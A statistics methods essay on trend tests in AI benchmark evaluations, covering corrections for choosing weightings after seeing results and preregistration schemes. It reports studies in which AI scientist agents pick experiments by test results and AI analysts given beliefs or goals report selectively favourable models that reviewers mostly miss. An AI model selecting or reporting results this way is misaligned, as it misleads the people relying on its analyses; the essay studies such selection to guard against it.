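The weights are also open to question. The last two "generations" are both Claude Opus 4.7, first without extended reasoning and then with it, but equal spacing treats them as a full generation apart. Giving both configurations the same weight, (0, 1, 2, 3, 3), changes the run-level result only a little (z = 2.37, p = 0.018). Leaving out the configuration with reasoning weakens the result (z = 1.72, p = 0.085), partly because it removes data.

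The run-level z ranges from 1.38 to 2.62 over all monotone weights. An analyst who wanted a non-significant result could have got one with a cut after the first generation, but no monotone weights would have turned this rise into a fall. "False alarms rose" is therefore a much safer description here than any one-directional description of GPT-4o's collisions. A trend test can't show whether Anthropic's alignment training caused the rise, as Fukui's interpretation suggests, because successive models differ in many other ways.

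### What AI systems select when they run the analysis

The studies of selective analysis discussed here show how selection works for related choices, such as which metric or model to report, but none measures how often evaluators choose trend weights after seeing their results.

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested two "AI scientist" systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, which plan experiments, run them and write papers without human help. In one experiment, they tested whether the systems would report whichever measure made their results look better. They invented a task of classifying sequences of coloured shapes and two equally reasonable measures of accuracy. One gives more weight to sequences with many different shapes, and the other to sequences with many different colours. They mislabelled some of the test data so that one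 measure would come out lower than the other. Each system did the task 40 times, ten for each combination of mislabelling and order in which the instructions listed the measures.

They found no evidence that the systems tended to report the more favourable measure. When the shape measure came first in the instructions, Agent Laboratory reported only that measure in all 20 runs, including the ten in which it was less favourable. When the colour measure came first, Agent Laboratory usually reported both, but it reported only the shape measure in three of the ten runs where shape was more favourable and in none of the ten where it was not. Chance could easily produce this difference (p = 0.21 by Fisher's exact test). The AI Scientist v2 reported both measures in about half of its runs and often substituted a measure of its own.

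An arbitrary choice of this kind is less harmful than a flattering one because it doesn't depend on the results. But ten runs per condition are too few to detect a moderate preference for flattering measures, and the experiment covers only two systems.

In another experiment, Luo and colleagues found strong selection based on test results. Both systems score several candidate experiments and carry the best one forward. The researchers took sets of five candidates, ranked by their results on training and validation data, and reversed the test results so that the worst candidate had the best test score. If the systems had ignored test results, the reversal would not have changed their choices.

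| Share of 200 trials | Original test results | Reversed test results |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory chose the best candidate | 78.5% | 43.5% |
| Agent Laboratory chose the worst candidate | 1.0% | 10.0% |
| The AI Scientist v2 chose the best candidate | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| The AI Scientist v2 chose the worst candidate | 0.0% | 49.0% |

The 200 trials come from only 20 research projects, so the published p-values are probably too small, but shifts of this size are hard to attribute to chance. Choosing the candidate with the best test score has the same effect as choosing the weighting with the largest z, and readers can rarely detect this selection from the finished paper. An AI auditor that checked for this and three other faults was right 51% of the time when given only the paper, about the same as guessing, and 74% of the time when also given the logs and code.

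Two 2026 studies each gave many AI analysts the same data. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, ran 4,946 analyses with four language models on three data sets, including the one on soccer referees and red cards. Each analyst received a fixed hypothesis, a fixed quantity to estimate, and one of five sets of instructions, which ranged from a sceptical framing to an explicit demand to maximise the evidence for the hypothesis. A separate AI auditor judged 3,303 of the analyses to be sound.

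Depending on the data set, the share of analysts who declared the hypothesis supported was 34 to 66 percentage points higher under the most demanding instructions than under the sceptical ones. The auditor rejected 57% of the analyses under the most demanding instructions and 23% under neutral ones. These rejections narrowed the gap but did not close it. Telling the analyst only that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible made a modest difference.

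Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, found that a stated belief can be enough to cause selective reporting. They gave agents opposing beliefs on four questions, such as whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state, and told all of them to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models in ten rounds and chose one to report. With 20 agents for each belief on each question, the study produced 160 reports.

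On immigration, the two camps' average estimates differed by 2.0 percentage points, compared with 2.8 points between human researchers with opposing views who had analysed the same survey. When Miao and colleagues shuffled the data to break any link between immigration and attitudes to welfare, the camps' average estimates still differed by 0.8 points (p = 0.000001). This is close to a direct test of selection under a true null hypothesis, and it shows that selection alone can produce opposing findings.

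In the first of the ten rounds, the two camps got nearly identical results. The gap grew as agents used earlier results to decide what to try next, and grew again when they picked a model to report. This may explain why beliefs mattered more here than in the experiment by Bertran and colleagues, whose analysts did not have to fit a hundred models before choosing one.

Reviewers caught little of it. An AI reviewer found no major methodological error in 137 of the 160 reports (86%), and a majority of human reviewers passed 31 of a sample of 40. Most of the reported models were reasonable on their own, like the three weightings in the running example. An analysis took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68, so almost anyone can now run a search that would once have taken a research team weeks.

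Both studies show what AI analysts do under instructions that the researchers wrote, but not how often people give such instructions or how often evaluators keep only the results they like.

### Removing questions after seeing the answers

Selection is easier to assess when authors document it. In *Knowing the Rules, Applying the Rules*, Li and Huang (2026) wrote 3,000 multiple-choice questions, half on theory and half on cases, about Bazi, a traditional Chinese system for interpreting a person's life from the time of birth. After six AI systems had answered the questions, Li and Huang removed 508 based on the results: 477 that all six systems had answered correctly, 30 that five had answered correctly, and one that none had.

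Li and Huang state that the remaining 2,492 questions are not an independent test. They call the confidence intervals for this set descriptive, claim no guaranteed error rates for it, and keep the original set as the reference for comparisons before selection. They also published the list of deleted questions.

Their main finding is that every system did better on theory than on cases, and the deletions made this gap look larger. Of the 508 deleted questions, 462 were about cases, and nearly all of them were easy for these systems. Kimi-K3, the highest-scoring system, got 86.0% on theory and 60.9% on cases in the final set, a gap of 25 percentage points. From the published counts, I calculate a gap of 11 to 16 points on the original questions. All six systems did better on theory in both sets, so the finding stands, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the deletions.

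A label such as "descriptive" means that readers shouldn't treat an interval as a test, but it doesn't correct the estimate. Readers can correct the estimate here only because Li and Huang disclosed what they removed and why.

### What developers report

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a December 2025 paper, found no statistically significant sign that developers optimize for particular benchmarks or report them selectively. It puts model capabilities and benchmark difficulty on one scale, so that models can be compared even if they were tested on different benchmarks. The experiments above show that selection is easy and hard to detect, but this result suggests that it may not be common in published benchmark results.

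This evidence is more relevant to practice than an experiment in which researchers tell an agent what to believe, because it concerns results that developers published. It is a reason not to assume that a developer's favourable result was selectively reported. However, ordinary differences between models and benchmarks could hide a modest amount of selection.

The study also uses overall benchmark results, which do not depend on the choice of trend weights. A developer could report every benchmark in full and still pick whichever of several weightings of the difficulty tiers gave the smallest p-value.

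## How to test several weightings and keep a valid p-value

An analyst can try several weightings and still report a valid p-value by calculating it for the whole search. For the best of three weightings in the running example, the p-value is the probability, if there is no trend, that at least one of the three z-values would be at least as far from zero as 2.28. This probability is 0.046, about twice the nominal 0.022. The argument for fixing the weights in advance allows this calculation, because "run these three tests and take the largest z" is a single procedure, and the evaluator can work out how often it would mislead before seeing any results.

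The table shows what several procedures give for the running example (10 of 30, 20 of 40 and 30 of 50 tasks solved).

| Procedure | Weightings it allows for | One-sided p | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary trend test | (0, 1, 2) only | 0.011 | 0.022 |
| MERT | A fixed compromise between the two jumps | 0.011 | 0.022 |
| Bartholomew's test | All monotone weights | 0.022 | 0.044 |
| Maximum test | (0, 1, 2), (0, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 1) | 0.023 | 0.046 |
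| Bonferroni correction | Any three | 0.034 | 0.067 |
| Pearson's chi-squared test | All possible weights | – | 0.069 |

Like the trend test itself, these procedures all assume that the tasks are independent. If related questions or repeated runs make the standard deviation too small, adjusting the p-value for trying several weightings does not correct the standard deviation.

### The Bonferroni correction

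The Bonferroni correction multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests. In the running example, this gives 3 × 0.0224 = 0.067, so the trend is no longer significant at the 5% level.

The Bonferroni correction does not depend on how the tests are related, so a reader can apply it to a published report that lists the tests but not the counts. However, it has less power than the maximum test. In the running example, the smallest nominal p-value must be at most 0.0167 under Bonferroni, compared with 0.024 under the maximum test. For the 36 combinations of slicing, threshold and scoring rule described earlier, the Bonferroni limit is 0.0014, which is very strict if most of the 36 analyses agree.

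### The maximum test

The maximum test takes the overlap into account. It has four steps:

1. Calculate z for each candidate weighting.
2. Take the z that is furthest from zero.
3. Calculate the correlation between each pair of z-values from the weights and the group sizes.
4. Find the probability that at least one of several normal variables with those correlations would be that far from zero.

Zheng and colleagues carry out the last step by simulation in their 2006 comparison. A computer draws many sets of normal variables with the right correlations and records the largest value in each set. The adjusted p-value is the proportion of these values at least as large as the observed one. Standard software can also calculate the probability directly. In the running example, the largest z must exceed 2.25 for significance at the 5% level, compared with 1.96 for one fixed weighting and 2.39 under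 Bonferroni.

Each weighting can have its own adjusted p-value, the probability that at least one of the three z-values would be as far from zero as that weighting's z, or farther. The adjustment raises the nominal p-value from 0.022 to 0.046 for (0, 1, 2), from 0.035 to 0.070 for (0, 1, 1) and from 0.064 to 0.12 for (0, 0, 1).

Hothorn and Hothorn (2009), in *Order-restricted Scores Test for the Evaluation of Population-based Case-control Studies*, apply the test to a gene variant and melanoma, a skin cancer, in 24 patients and 99 people without the disease. Of the three candidate weightings, the late-jump weights (0, 0, 1) gave the largest z, 2.19, which has a nominal one-sided p-value of 0.014. The adjusted p-value was 0.0304. When they replaced the three candidates with 101, using every middle weight from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, the adjusted p-value rose only to 0.0315. With three groups,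 an evaluator who already adjusts for three well-separated weightings can include all the monotone ones with almost no further increase in the p-value.

The maximum test also has good power. Hothorn and Hothorn simulated 10,000 data sets for each pattern, with 200 patients and 200 controls per data set. The maximum test detected a trend in 84% to 86% of them, whichever pattern was true. A test using only the weighting that matched the true pattern would have detected a trend in 88% to 91%. A test using the weights for an early jump when the true jump was late, or the reverse, detected a trend in only 23% to 28%.

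The weighting with the smallest adjusted p-value is a less reliable guide to the pattern. When the true pattern was a steady climb, the test detected a trend in 84% of the data sets but identified the steady climb in only 53%. In most of the others, it indicated one of the jumps. An evaluator can therefore claim a trend based on the adjusted p-value, but should be more cautious about claiming that the gain comes at a particular step.

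#### Shuffling the outcomes

When groups are small, the normal approximation may be poor, and shuffling is safer. In the running example, a computer would keep the 120 tasks in their groups, reassign the 60 successes among them at random, recalculate all three z-values and record the one furthest from zero. It would repeat this many times. The adjusted p-value is the proportion of shuffles in which the recorded value is at least as far from zero as the one from the real data. Hothorn and Hothorn used 49,999 shuffles on the melanoma data and got 0.036 for the late-jump weights, close to the 0.030 from the normal approximation.

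The shuffles must match the design of the study. If the data have strata, such as men and women, Hothorn and Hothorn allow shuffling only within each stratum. By the same reasoning, an evaluator who ran the same 40 tasks at low, medium and high effort should shuffle the three results within each task.

Shuffling can also cover choices that change the table, so it can cover all 36 analyses. The evaluator keeps each task's results under the four scoring rules together and shuffles the task lengths among the tasks. After each shuffle, the evaluator repeats all 36 analyses and records the smallest p-value. The adjusted p-value is the proportion of shuffles in which the smallest p-value is at least as small as the one from the real data. The evaluator doesn't need a formula for the correlations, because the analyses overlap in the shuffled data just as they do in the real data. The method requires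 the result of every task under every scoring rule. If the benchmark contains families of related tasks, the evaluator should shuffle whole families.

### One combined statistic

Another approach is to combine the candidate weightings into one statistic instead of picking the best. The maximin efficiency robust test, or MERT, starts from the two candidates with the lowest correlation, which Zheng and colleagues call the extreme pair. It adds their z-values and divides by the standard deviation of the sum:

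z(MERT) = (z₁ + z₂) / √[2(1 + ρ)]

In the running example, the extreme pair is (0, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 1), with ρ = 0.49. The test statistic is (2.11 + 1.85) / 1.73 = 2.30, with a two-sided p-value of 0.022. The p-value needs no correction for multiple tests because there is only one statistic.

The combined statistic is the best compromise for a larger set of candidates only if each other candidate's correlations with the two members of the extreme pair add up to at least 1 + ρ. The weights (0, 1, 2) easily meet this condition, since their correlations add up to 0.84 + 0.88 = 1.72 and 1 + ρ is 1.49.

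For three groups, MERT is an ordinary trend test. Adding the two z-values is the same as dividing each set of weights by its standard deviation and then adding the two sets, which gives the weights (0, 0.53, 1) in the running example. These weights depend only on the group sizes, so they are fixed before the results are known. If the first and last groups are the same size, MERT is identical to the test with weights (0, 1, 2). An evaluator with three groups therefore gains little from using MERT instead of equally spaced weights.

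MERT's efficiency relative to the best single weighting is at least (1 + ρ)/2. This is 0.74 in the running example, so in the worst case an evaluator using MERT would need about a third more tasks for the same power. The table illustrates this with simulations by Zheng and colleagues, which used 250 patients, 250 controls and a variant frequency of 30%. The lowest correlation in them was about 0.31.

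| Power | Steady climb | Early jump | Late jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching single weighting | 81% | 81% | 79% |
| (0, 1, 2) only | 81% | 72% | 54% |
| MERT | 79% | 62% | 62% |
| Maximum of three | 77% | 75% | 73% |
| Pearson's chi-squared | 73% | 72% | 69% |

MERT did slightly better than the maximum test for a steady climb and much worse for either jump. Zheng and colleagues advise choosing between them by the lowest correlation among the candidates. At 0.75 or above, the two have similar power, and the simpler MERT is sufficient. Below 0.50, the maximum test is noticeably more powerful. Hothorn and Hothorn set the threshold for preferring the maximum test at 0.70. The lowest correlation in the running example is just below 0.50, which favours the maximum test. If the first and last groups are the same size, the correlation reaches 0.75 only when the middle group is at most a third the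 size of either.

An evaluator can raise the lowest correlation by ruling out a pattern beforehand. Without the early jump, the extreme pair in the running example would be (0, 1, 2) and (0, 0, 1), with a correlation of 0.88. The risk is that the excluded pattern is the true one. In one simulation where it was, MERT had 64% power, the maximum of the two remaining tests had 84%, and Pearson's test had 90%.

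Lee (2016), in *Optimal Trend Tests for Genetic Association Studies of Heterogeneous Diseases*, proposes a related statistic, a weighted sum of the squared z-values. The analyst gives more influence to the candidates that seem more plausible. Under the null hypothesis, the sum follows a mixture of chi-squared distributions, and there is again only one test. If the three weightings in the running example have equal influence, the sum is 13.1 and the p-value is about 0.025. This is lower than the maximum test's 0.046 because all three z-values are fairly large. The sum would do worse than the maximum test if only one z-value were large.

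### Tukey's trend test

When the groups have numerical values, such as doses or task lengths, the usual disagreement is over how to space them. In 1985, John Tukey and two colleagues proposed testing for a trend with the raw values, their ranks and their logarithms, and taking the strongest result. They had no exact way to correct for choosing the best of three. *The Tukey trend test* (Schaarschmidt, Ritz and Hothorn, 2022) provides a correction based on the correlations between the fitted models. The correction also works for several outcomes measured on different scales, so an evaluator could use it for several scoring rules at once.

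Hothorn and Schaarschmidt adapt the test to proportions and illustrate it with an experiment on acrylamide, a chemical that can cause tumours. Groups of 44 to 47 mice drank water containing 0, 0.0875, 0.175, 0.35 or 0.70 millimoles per litre. Tumours appeared in 0, 2, 2, 6 and 6 mice, respectively. They fitted each spacing with three measures of effect: the odds ratio, the risk ratio and the risk difference. The p-values are one-sided, and those in each column are adjusted for the choice among the three spacings.

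| Spacing | Odds ratio | Risk ratio | Risk difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw dose | 0.0083 | 0.0059 | 0.0028 |
| Rank | 0.0061 | 0.0045 | 0.00069 |
| Logarithm | 0.0063 | 0.0044 | 0.00068 |

An analyst who had chosen the risk difference in advance could report a p-value of 0.00068. One who wanted to pick the best of all nine models would have to report 0.0013. That is almost double, though Hothorn and Schaarschmidt describe it as only slightly higher. The increase is still small for nine attempts because the models are so closely related.

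The measure of effect mattered more than the spacing here. Changing from the odds ratio to the risk difference divided the p-value for the logarithmic spacing by nine, while changing the spacing altered the p-values within each column by a factor of at most about four. The ordinary trend test with ranks as weights gives a one-sided p-value of 0.0015. The risk difference probably gives smaller p-values because its model estimates the variance from each group's own rate, and the control group had no tumours. Hothorn and Schaarschmidt add half a success and half a failure to each group to reduce such problems, but they stress that their method relies on large samples, and these data contain only 16 tumours.

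The maximum test can also be applied to the earlier example of tasks lasting 3 minutes, 30 minutes and 5 hours, where the decline had p = 0.012 with log minutes and p = 0.078 with minutes. Ranks give the same result as log minutes, because the three lengths are equally spaced on the log scale. The z-values for minutes and log minutes have a correlation of 0.90, and the maximum test gives an adjusted p-value of 0.018. An evaluator who could not decide between the two scales could have planned to use both, and would still have found a significant decline.

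Tukey's test covers only the patterns on its list, and all three spacings suit trends that continue to the highest dose. In the antifungal cream trial, every active concentration worked about equally well. Hothorn and Schaarschmidt analyzed that trial with a joint test of the three spacings and three comparisons of the placebo with the higher concentrations. After correction for all six tests, the p-values were 0.14 for the raw concentrations and 0.07 for both ranks and logarithms. The comparison of placebo with all the active concentrations together fit the actual pattern, and its p-value was below 0.001 even after the same correction.

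### Bartholomew's test

Bartholomew's test allows for every set of monotone weights, so the evaluator does not need to list candidates. In the running example the rates already rise, so no groups need merging and the statistic B is 5.33. From the mixture of chi-squared distributions given earlier, the one-sided p-value is

1/2 × 0.0209 + 0.169 × 0.0695 = 0.022

which is twice the 0.011 for fixed linear weights. Doubling it to allow for a fall as well gives 0.044. This is slightly below the maximum test's 0.046, because the best monotone weights fit the results a little better than (0, 1, 2) does.

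Bartholomew's test also avoids the choice of dose spacing, because it needs only the order of the doses. In the hypothetical dose example from Consiglio and colleagues, the p-value was 0.26 with raw doses and 0.033 with their logarithms. Bartholomew's test gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.024.

That figure is approximate, since each group has only ten subjects. Consiglio and colleagues developed exact versions of the test for such cases. One version considers only tables with the same total number of successes as the observed table. Its false-positive rate never exceeds 5% but is often well below it, which reduces its power. Three others fix only the group sizes, calculate the p-value for many possible values of the common success rate, and take the largest, with some refinements. These were less conservative and modestly more powerful, and none of the three was best in every setting.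 In the simplest settings all the tests had similar power, so when groups are small, using an exact version matters more than which one is used.

In Fukui's published AI evaluation, the run-level trend in false alarms had a two-sided p-value of 0.011 with equal spacing. Bartholomew's test gives about 0.041 after doubling, so the rise remains significant even if we allow for a search over all monotone weights in both directions. Only 15 of the 120 runs had a false alarm, so an exact version of the test or shuffling would be preferable here too.

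### Pearson's chi-squared test

Pearson's test accounts for a search over all possible weightings, because its statistic is the largest z² that any weights can produce. It gives p = 0.069 for the running example and 0.14 for Fukui's data.

A reader can use the same distribution to check a trend whose weights may have been chosen after seeing a plot of the data. The worst-case p-value is the probability that a chi-squared variable with k − 1 degrees of freedom exceeds the reported z². For the z of 2.28 in the running example, this is 0.074. With five groups, even a z of 3.0 has a worst-case p-value of 0.06, compared with a nominal p-value of 0.003. The calculation requires only z and the number of groups, but it does not account for changes to slices or scoring rules.

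Zheng and colleagues found that with three groups, the power of Pearson's test was usually less than 5 percentage points below that of the maximum test. The gap widens with more groups. A significant result from Pearson's test also shows only that the rates differ, so the evaluator has to look at the rates to see whether the differences follow the order of the groups.

### A trend under every monotone weighting

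A stricter approach is to claim a trend only if every monotone weighting gives a significant result. This needs no correction, because the smallest z cannot exceed the z for a weighting fixed in advance. Kimeldorf and colleagues recommend that analysts always report the smallest and largest statistics over all monotone weights.

To apply this standard, the evaluator only has to calculate z for each split of the groups into two blocks, even if the success rates do not rise at every step. The trend fails the test if any split shows no change or a fall.

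Kimeldorf and colleagues give three examples, using a t statistic that is almost the same as z in large samples:

- Juvenile courts in one county treated boys more severely than girls. Across all monotone weights for the four levels of severity, t was between 4.22 and 5.85 in size, so the difference was significant whatever the weights.
- Smokers and non-smokers rated an anti-smoking advertisement on a five-point scale. The statistic ranged from −0.81 to 1.05, so no monotone weights could produce a significant difference.
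- In a comparison of two ulcer treatments, t ranged from 1.42 to 2.51, so the conclusion depended on the weights.

They found cases like the first two more often than they had expected in published data.

In the running example, the smallest z is 1.85, which has a one-sided p-value of 0.032. An evaluator who had committed to testing for a rise could therefore say that the trend is significant for all monotone weights. Without that commitment, the evaluator would have to use the two-sided p-value of 0.064 and could not make that claim.

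This standard greatly reduces power. With a one-sided 5% cut-off and the group sizes in the running example, its false-positive rate is only about 1.2%. It will also usually miss a treatment that reaches its full effect at the lowest dose, however strong that effect is. In the antifungal trial, the weights (0, 0, 0, 1), which compare the highest concentration with the rest, give z = 0.43. The smallest z is therefore better as evidence that a reported trend does not depend on the weights than as the main test for a trend.

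### An exact p-value below all three nominal ones

Talluri and colleagues present their exact method as a correction for testing three weightings, but it can make a result look stronger. They apply it to a gene variant in 421 women with breast cancer and 423 without.

| | No copies | One copy | Two copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 167 | 200 | 54 |
| No cancer | 203 | 185 | 35 |

The nominal p-values are 0.0045 for (0, 1, 2), 0.0148 for (0, 1, 1) and 0.0313 for (0, 0, 1). The Bonferroni correction gives 0.0135. The exact method gives 0.0021, less than half the smallest nominal value.

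A p-value corrected for taking the smallest of three can't be lower than that smallest p-value. Whenever the test with weights (0, 1, 2) gives 0.0045 or less, the smallest of the three p-values is also 0.0045 or less, so the smallest p-value is at least as likely to be that low as the p-value from that one test.

The exact method avoids this limit because it ranks outcomes by their probability under the null hypothesis, not by their largest z. It calculates the probability of every possible combination of the three test statistics and adds up the probabilities of those that are no more probable than the observed one. Fisher's exact test for small tables uses a similar definition of "at least as extreme". Because an improbable combination does not necessarily have a large z, the result is not an adjusted version of the smallest p-value.

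The group sizes in this example create a further problem. Because 421 and 423 have no common factor, almost every combination of test statistics can come from only one table of counts. The method therefore ranks whole tables, and a table can be improbable just because an unusual number of women overall carry the variant, which is no evidence of a link with cancer. The result also becomes very sensitive to the assumed frequencies of the variant. A large-sample approximation to this ranking gives a p-value of about 0.002 if the frequencies come from the women without cancer, which is close to the published figure, but about 0.09 if they come from both groups together.

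The simulations that supported the method used equal groups of 1,000, where many tables produce each combination and this problem does not arise. For the breast cancer data, the maximum test gives about 0.0105 and Pearson's test gives 0.017, the same p-value as in the original study. Either is safer to report than 0.0021.

### Which weightings belong on the list

An adjusted p-value is valid only if the adjustment covers every weighting the evaluator would have been willing to report. Suppose the evaluator in the running example would also have reported that medium effort works best if the results had looked that way. The corresponding weights are (0, 1, 0), which *Genome-wide association testing in malaria studies in the presence of overdominance* adds to the usual three weightings for gene variants that have their greatest effect in people with one copy. These weights give z = 0 here, but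 including them still raises the adjusted p-value from 0.046 to 0.062, because they could have produced a significant result with other counts.

An evaluator can avoid this problem by listing the candidate weightings before seeing the results. Otherwise, the evaluator has to reconstruct the list honestly, including the weightings that failed and those they would have tried if the results had been different. Saved code and logs show only the tests the evaluator ran. Bartholomew's test is appropriate if the evaluator would have counted any monotone pattern as a finding, and Pearson's is appropriate if they would have counted any pattern at all.

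The correction must also be chosen before seeing the results. In the running example, the p-value is 0.022 with MERT, 0.025 with Lee's sum, 0.046 with the maximum test and 0.069 with Pearson's test. Each is valid if the evaluator planned to use that test, but running all four and choosing the smallest p-value is another uncorrected search. An evaluator who can't reconstruct the list of weightings tried can treat the trend as a hypothesis and test it with one fixed weighting on new tasks.

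## What to fix before an evaluation and what to report after it

To report a trend with a valid p-value, an evaluator should fix the analysis before the model attempts any of the tasks. Afterwards, the evaluator should publish the counts for each group and a record of everything they tried, so that readers can check the p-value and apply other weights if they disagree with the evaluator's choice.

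### What the plan should fix

A plan has to settle every decision that could change the p-value. The table shows what it might contain for the running example.

| Decision | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Groups and boundaries | Low, medium and high effort, with 30, 40 and 50 tasks assigned at random |
| Weights | (0, 1, 2) |
| Scoring rule | One attempt per task, solved if the answer passes every automatic check within the time limit |
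| Exclusions | Drop a task only if two reviewers who have not seen the model's answers agree that it has no correct solution |
| Unit of analysis | The task, with translations of one problem counted as a single task |
| Direction | Two-sided |
| Significance level | 5% |

An evaluator who can't settle on one weighting can list several, along with the test that will adjust for the choice among them.

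A good way to check a plan is to ask whether two analysts, given the plan and the model's raw answers, would independently get the same p-value. "Test for a trend across difficulty tiers" fails this check because it doesn't state the weights. A plan that states the weights can still be ambiguous. If one tier covers tasks of one to four hours and the next covers four to eight, an analyst could put a four-hour task in either.

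Evaluation plans also often omit how to score runs that end without an answer. Suppose 8 of the 20 failures at high effort in the running example were runs that hit the time limit. Counting them as failures gives 30 of 50 tasks solved and a p-value of 0.022, while dropping them as invalid gives 30 of 42 and a p-value of 0.001. Both rules are common, so the plan has to specify one. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) committed to rerunning each unusable answer once with the same settings, dropping it if it was still unusable, and discarding a model's results if more than half of its answers were unusable. The last rule removed one of their 20 models, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, from the analysis.

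*Best Practice* (2026) goes further and describes preregistration as best practice for AI evaluations. It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the US, the UK and the EU. Under its definition, evaluators approve both the experiments and draft reports of the results before they start setting up the model for testing. Drafting the report early is useful for a trend test because the evaluator has to decide what to say if the trend is not significant.

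Plans sometimes have to change. If a grader turns out to reject correct answers, for example, the evaluator should fix it and report the results with both the original and corrected grader.

### Why a date is not enough

In a clinical trial, a dated plan is good evidence that the results did not influence the analysis, because researchers register the plan before the results exist. Thomas and colleagues point out that this protection disappears when the data come from a language model that anyone can already query. An evaluator could run all 120 tasks on Monday, see that (0, 0, 1) fits best, register that weighting on Tuesday and run the tasks again on Wednesday. The plan would have a genuine date earlier than the reported run, even though Monday's results had determined the weighting.

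How much this rehearsal helps depends on the source of the noise. If the model answers identically on every run, a chance trend from Monday will appear again on Wednesday. If all the noise comes from variation between runs, the rehearsal gives no advantage. If half the variance comes from the choice of tasks and half from variation between runs, a trend that was significant by chance on Monday will also be significant on Wednesday about 18% of the time, instead of 5%.

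There are three ways to make the date meaningful, and each keeps some of the data out of the evaluator's reach while they write the plan.

**Held-back items.** The evaluator explores one part of the benchmark and tests the trend on the rest. The Network recommends three separate sets: two to five items for first experiments, 70–80% of the items for tuning prompts and settings, and 20–30% for the final evaluation. It calls these percentages a rule of thumb, but they suit a trend test poorly because they leave few items for the final evaluation. In the running example, a quarter of the 120 tasks is 30. If the true success rates were equal to the observed ones, a test on 30 tasks would detect the trend about 21% of the time, compared with 63% for all 120. Choosing weights takes less data than tuning prompts, so an evaluator could explore 30 tasks and test on the other 90, which would detect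 the trend about 51% of the time.

Held-back items protect the p-value only if nobody runs the model on them early, so it helps if someone else keeps them. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* offers developers voluntary tests on blind data in a sequestered environment. This is mainly meant to keep test items out of training data, but it would also prevent early runs.

**Newly written items.** If the items do not exist when the evaluator registers the plan, the registration date is as good evidence that the plan came before the data as it is in a clinical trial. But new items take a lot of work to write, and the item writers must not test drafts on the model and discard the ones that don't fit the pattern. The new tiers also have to match the old ones in difficulty, or the trend will reflect a change in the item writers' standards.

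The evaluator can register the plan now and apply it to the next suitable model that has not yet been released. This requires no new items, and anyone can check that the plan predates the release. But the test is then about the next model, not the current one. If the tasks stay in the same groups, any accident in how difficulty is spread among those groups will affect both models. An outside evaluator who tests models before release can get the same protection without waiting, by registering the plan before receiving access. A developer can't do this because its staff can query the model throughout development.

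For a claim about one model, I would most trust held-back items that someone else keeps. Waiting for the next model works better for general claims, such as the claim that extra reasoning helps on a certain type of task.

### An experiment with the next model

Thomas and colleagues measured how well the last of these remedies works against deliberate manipulation. They studied research that uses language models as measuring instruments, for instance to label texts. A researcher doing such work can reword the prompt or change the model's settings until the labels support the desired conclusion.

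Thomas and colleagues chose two tasks with known answers. In the first, a model labelled 100 peer reviews of scientific papers as written by a human or by AI. The reviews were from 2020, before AI chatbots were widely available, so they took the true share of AI-written reviews to be 0%. In the second, a model compared 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. The diarists received no treatment between the two days, and the second day was lower in about half of the pairs. Thomas and colleagues counted a false effect if the model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or judged the second day lower in at least 53% of the pairs.

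The researchers tried 11 configurations on 20 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Some configurations nudged the model towards the false answer, such as a prompt that presented polished wording as possible evidence of AI writing. Others changed only technical settings, such as the randomness of the output or the number of items in each prompt. Whenever a configuration produced a false effect, they checked whether it did so again on the next model released.

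| | Peer reviews | Food diaries |
|---|---|---|
| Usable results (one model, one configuration) | 197 | 184 |
| False effects | 23 | 44 |
| False effects that did not recur in the next model | 17 (73.9%) | 32 (72.7%) |
| 95% confidence interval | 54–88% | 58–84% |
| Did not recur in the preregistered test | 1 of 1 | 5 of 6 |

The test was preregistered on 25 March 2026, six days before xAI released Grok 4.20, the first eligible model. Of the seven configurations that had produced a false effect on the previous model, GPT 5.4, six did not produce one on Grok 4.20. Seven cases are few, and all compare the same two models. Even if they were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the proportion that did not repeat the false effect would run from about 49% to 97%.

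In the published results for the diary task, 24% of all usable results were false effects, and 27% of the false effects recurred in the next model. A configuration that had produced a false effect once was therefore barely more likely than any other to produce one again. In the review task, the figures were 12% and 26%, so some of the manipulation carried over. Four of the six recurrences in that task came from configurations that put ten reviews into one prompt.

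Committing in advance removes the advantage of searching but not the ordinary false-positive rate, which was high in the diary task because the threshold was low. A model that guessed at random would judge the second day lower in at least 53 of 100 pairs about 31% of the time. Thomas and colleagues note that a one-sided test at the 5% level would require 59%. Only two of the 184 diary results reached 59%, and neither did so again in the next model.

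Thomas and colleagues also considered a researcher who tries to get a false effect past the protocol by registering either the configuration with the largest false effect on the latest model or the one that had worked most often so far. At least 60% of the false effects still failed to recur. When they looked at one company's models at a time, at least 50% failed to recur, though some of these groups were very small. To test real effects, they resampled the diaries so that the second day really was lower in 55% to 95% of the pairs. They detected the effect with the next model about as often as with a second measurement using the same model.

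Waiting for a new model without committing to a plan gives much less protection. Four of the six models released after the registration still produced a false effect under at least one configuration. On Grok 4.20, three of the 11 configurations produced a false effect in the diary task, and two of them had not done so on GPT 5.4. A researcher who privately registered all 11 could have reported one of the three that produced an effect and hidden the other plans. Registries make this harder. AsPredicted flags and blocks near-duplicate plans, and the Open Science Framework (OSF) makes registered plans public after an embargo.

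The wait for the next eligible model is usually short. For a researcher who registered on a random day between August 2025 and May 2026, the median was 10.3 days.

The claim that the protocol would work equally well for capability benchmarks is an inference. In the experiment, the model is the measuring instrument and the facts stay the same, so a result that disappears with the next model was probably an artefact. A benchmark measures the model itself, so if one model improves only at high effort and its successor improves at every step, the first pattern may have been due to chance, or the two models may really differ. The findings apply more directly to benchmarks in which a language model grades the answers. An evaluator could commit to having the next eligible model regrade those answers, and check whether the trend survives.

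### What to disclose

The following items give readers enough information to repeat the trend test and to judge how many other tests the evaluator could have reported.

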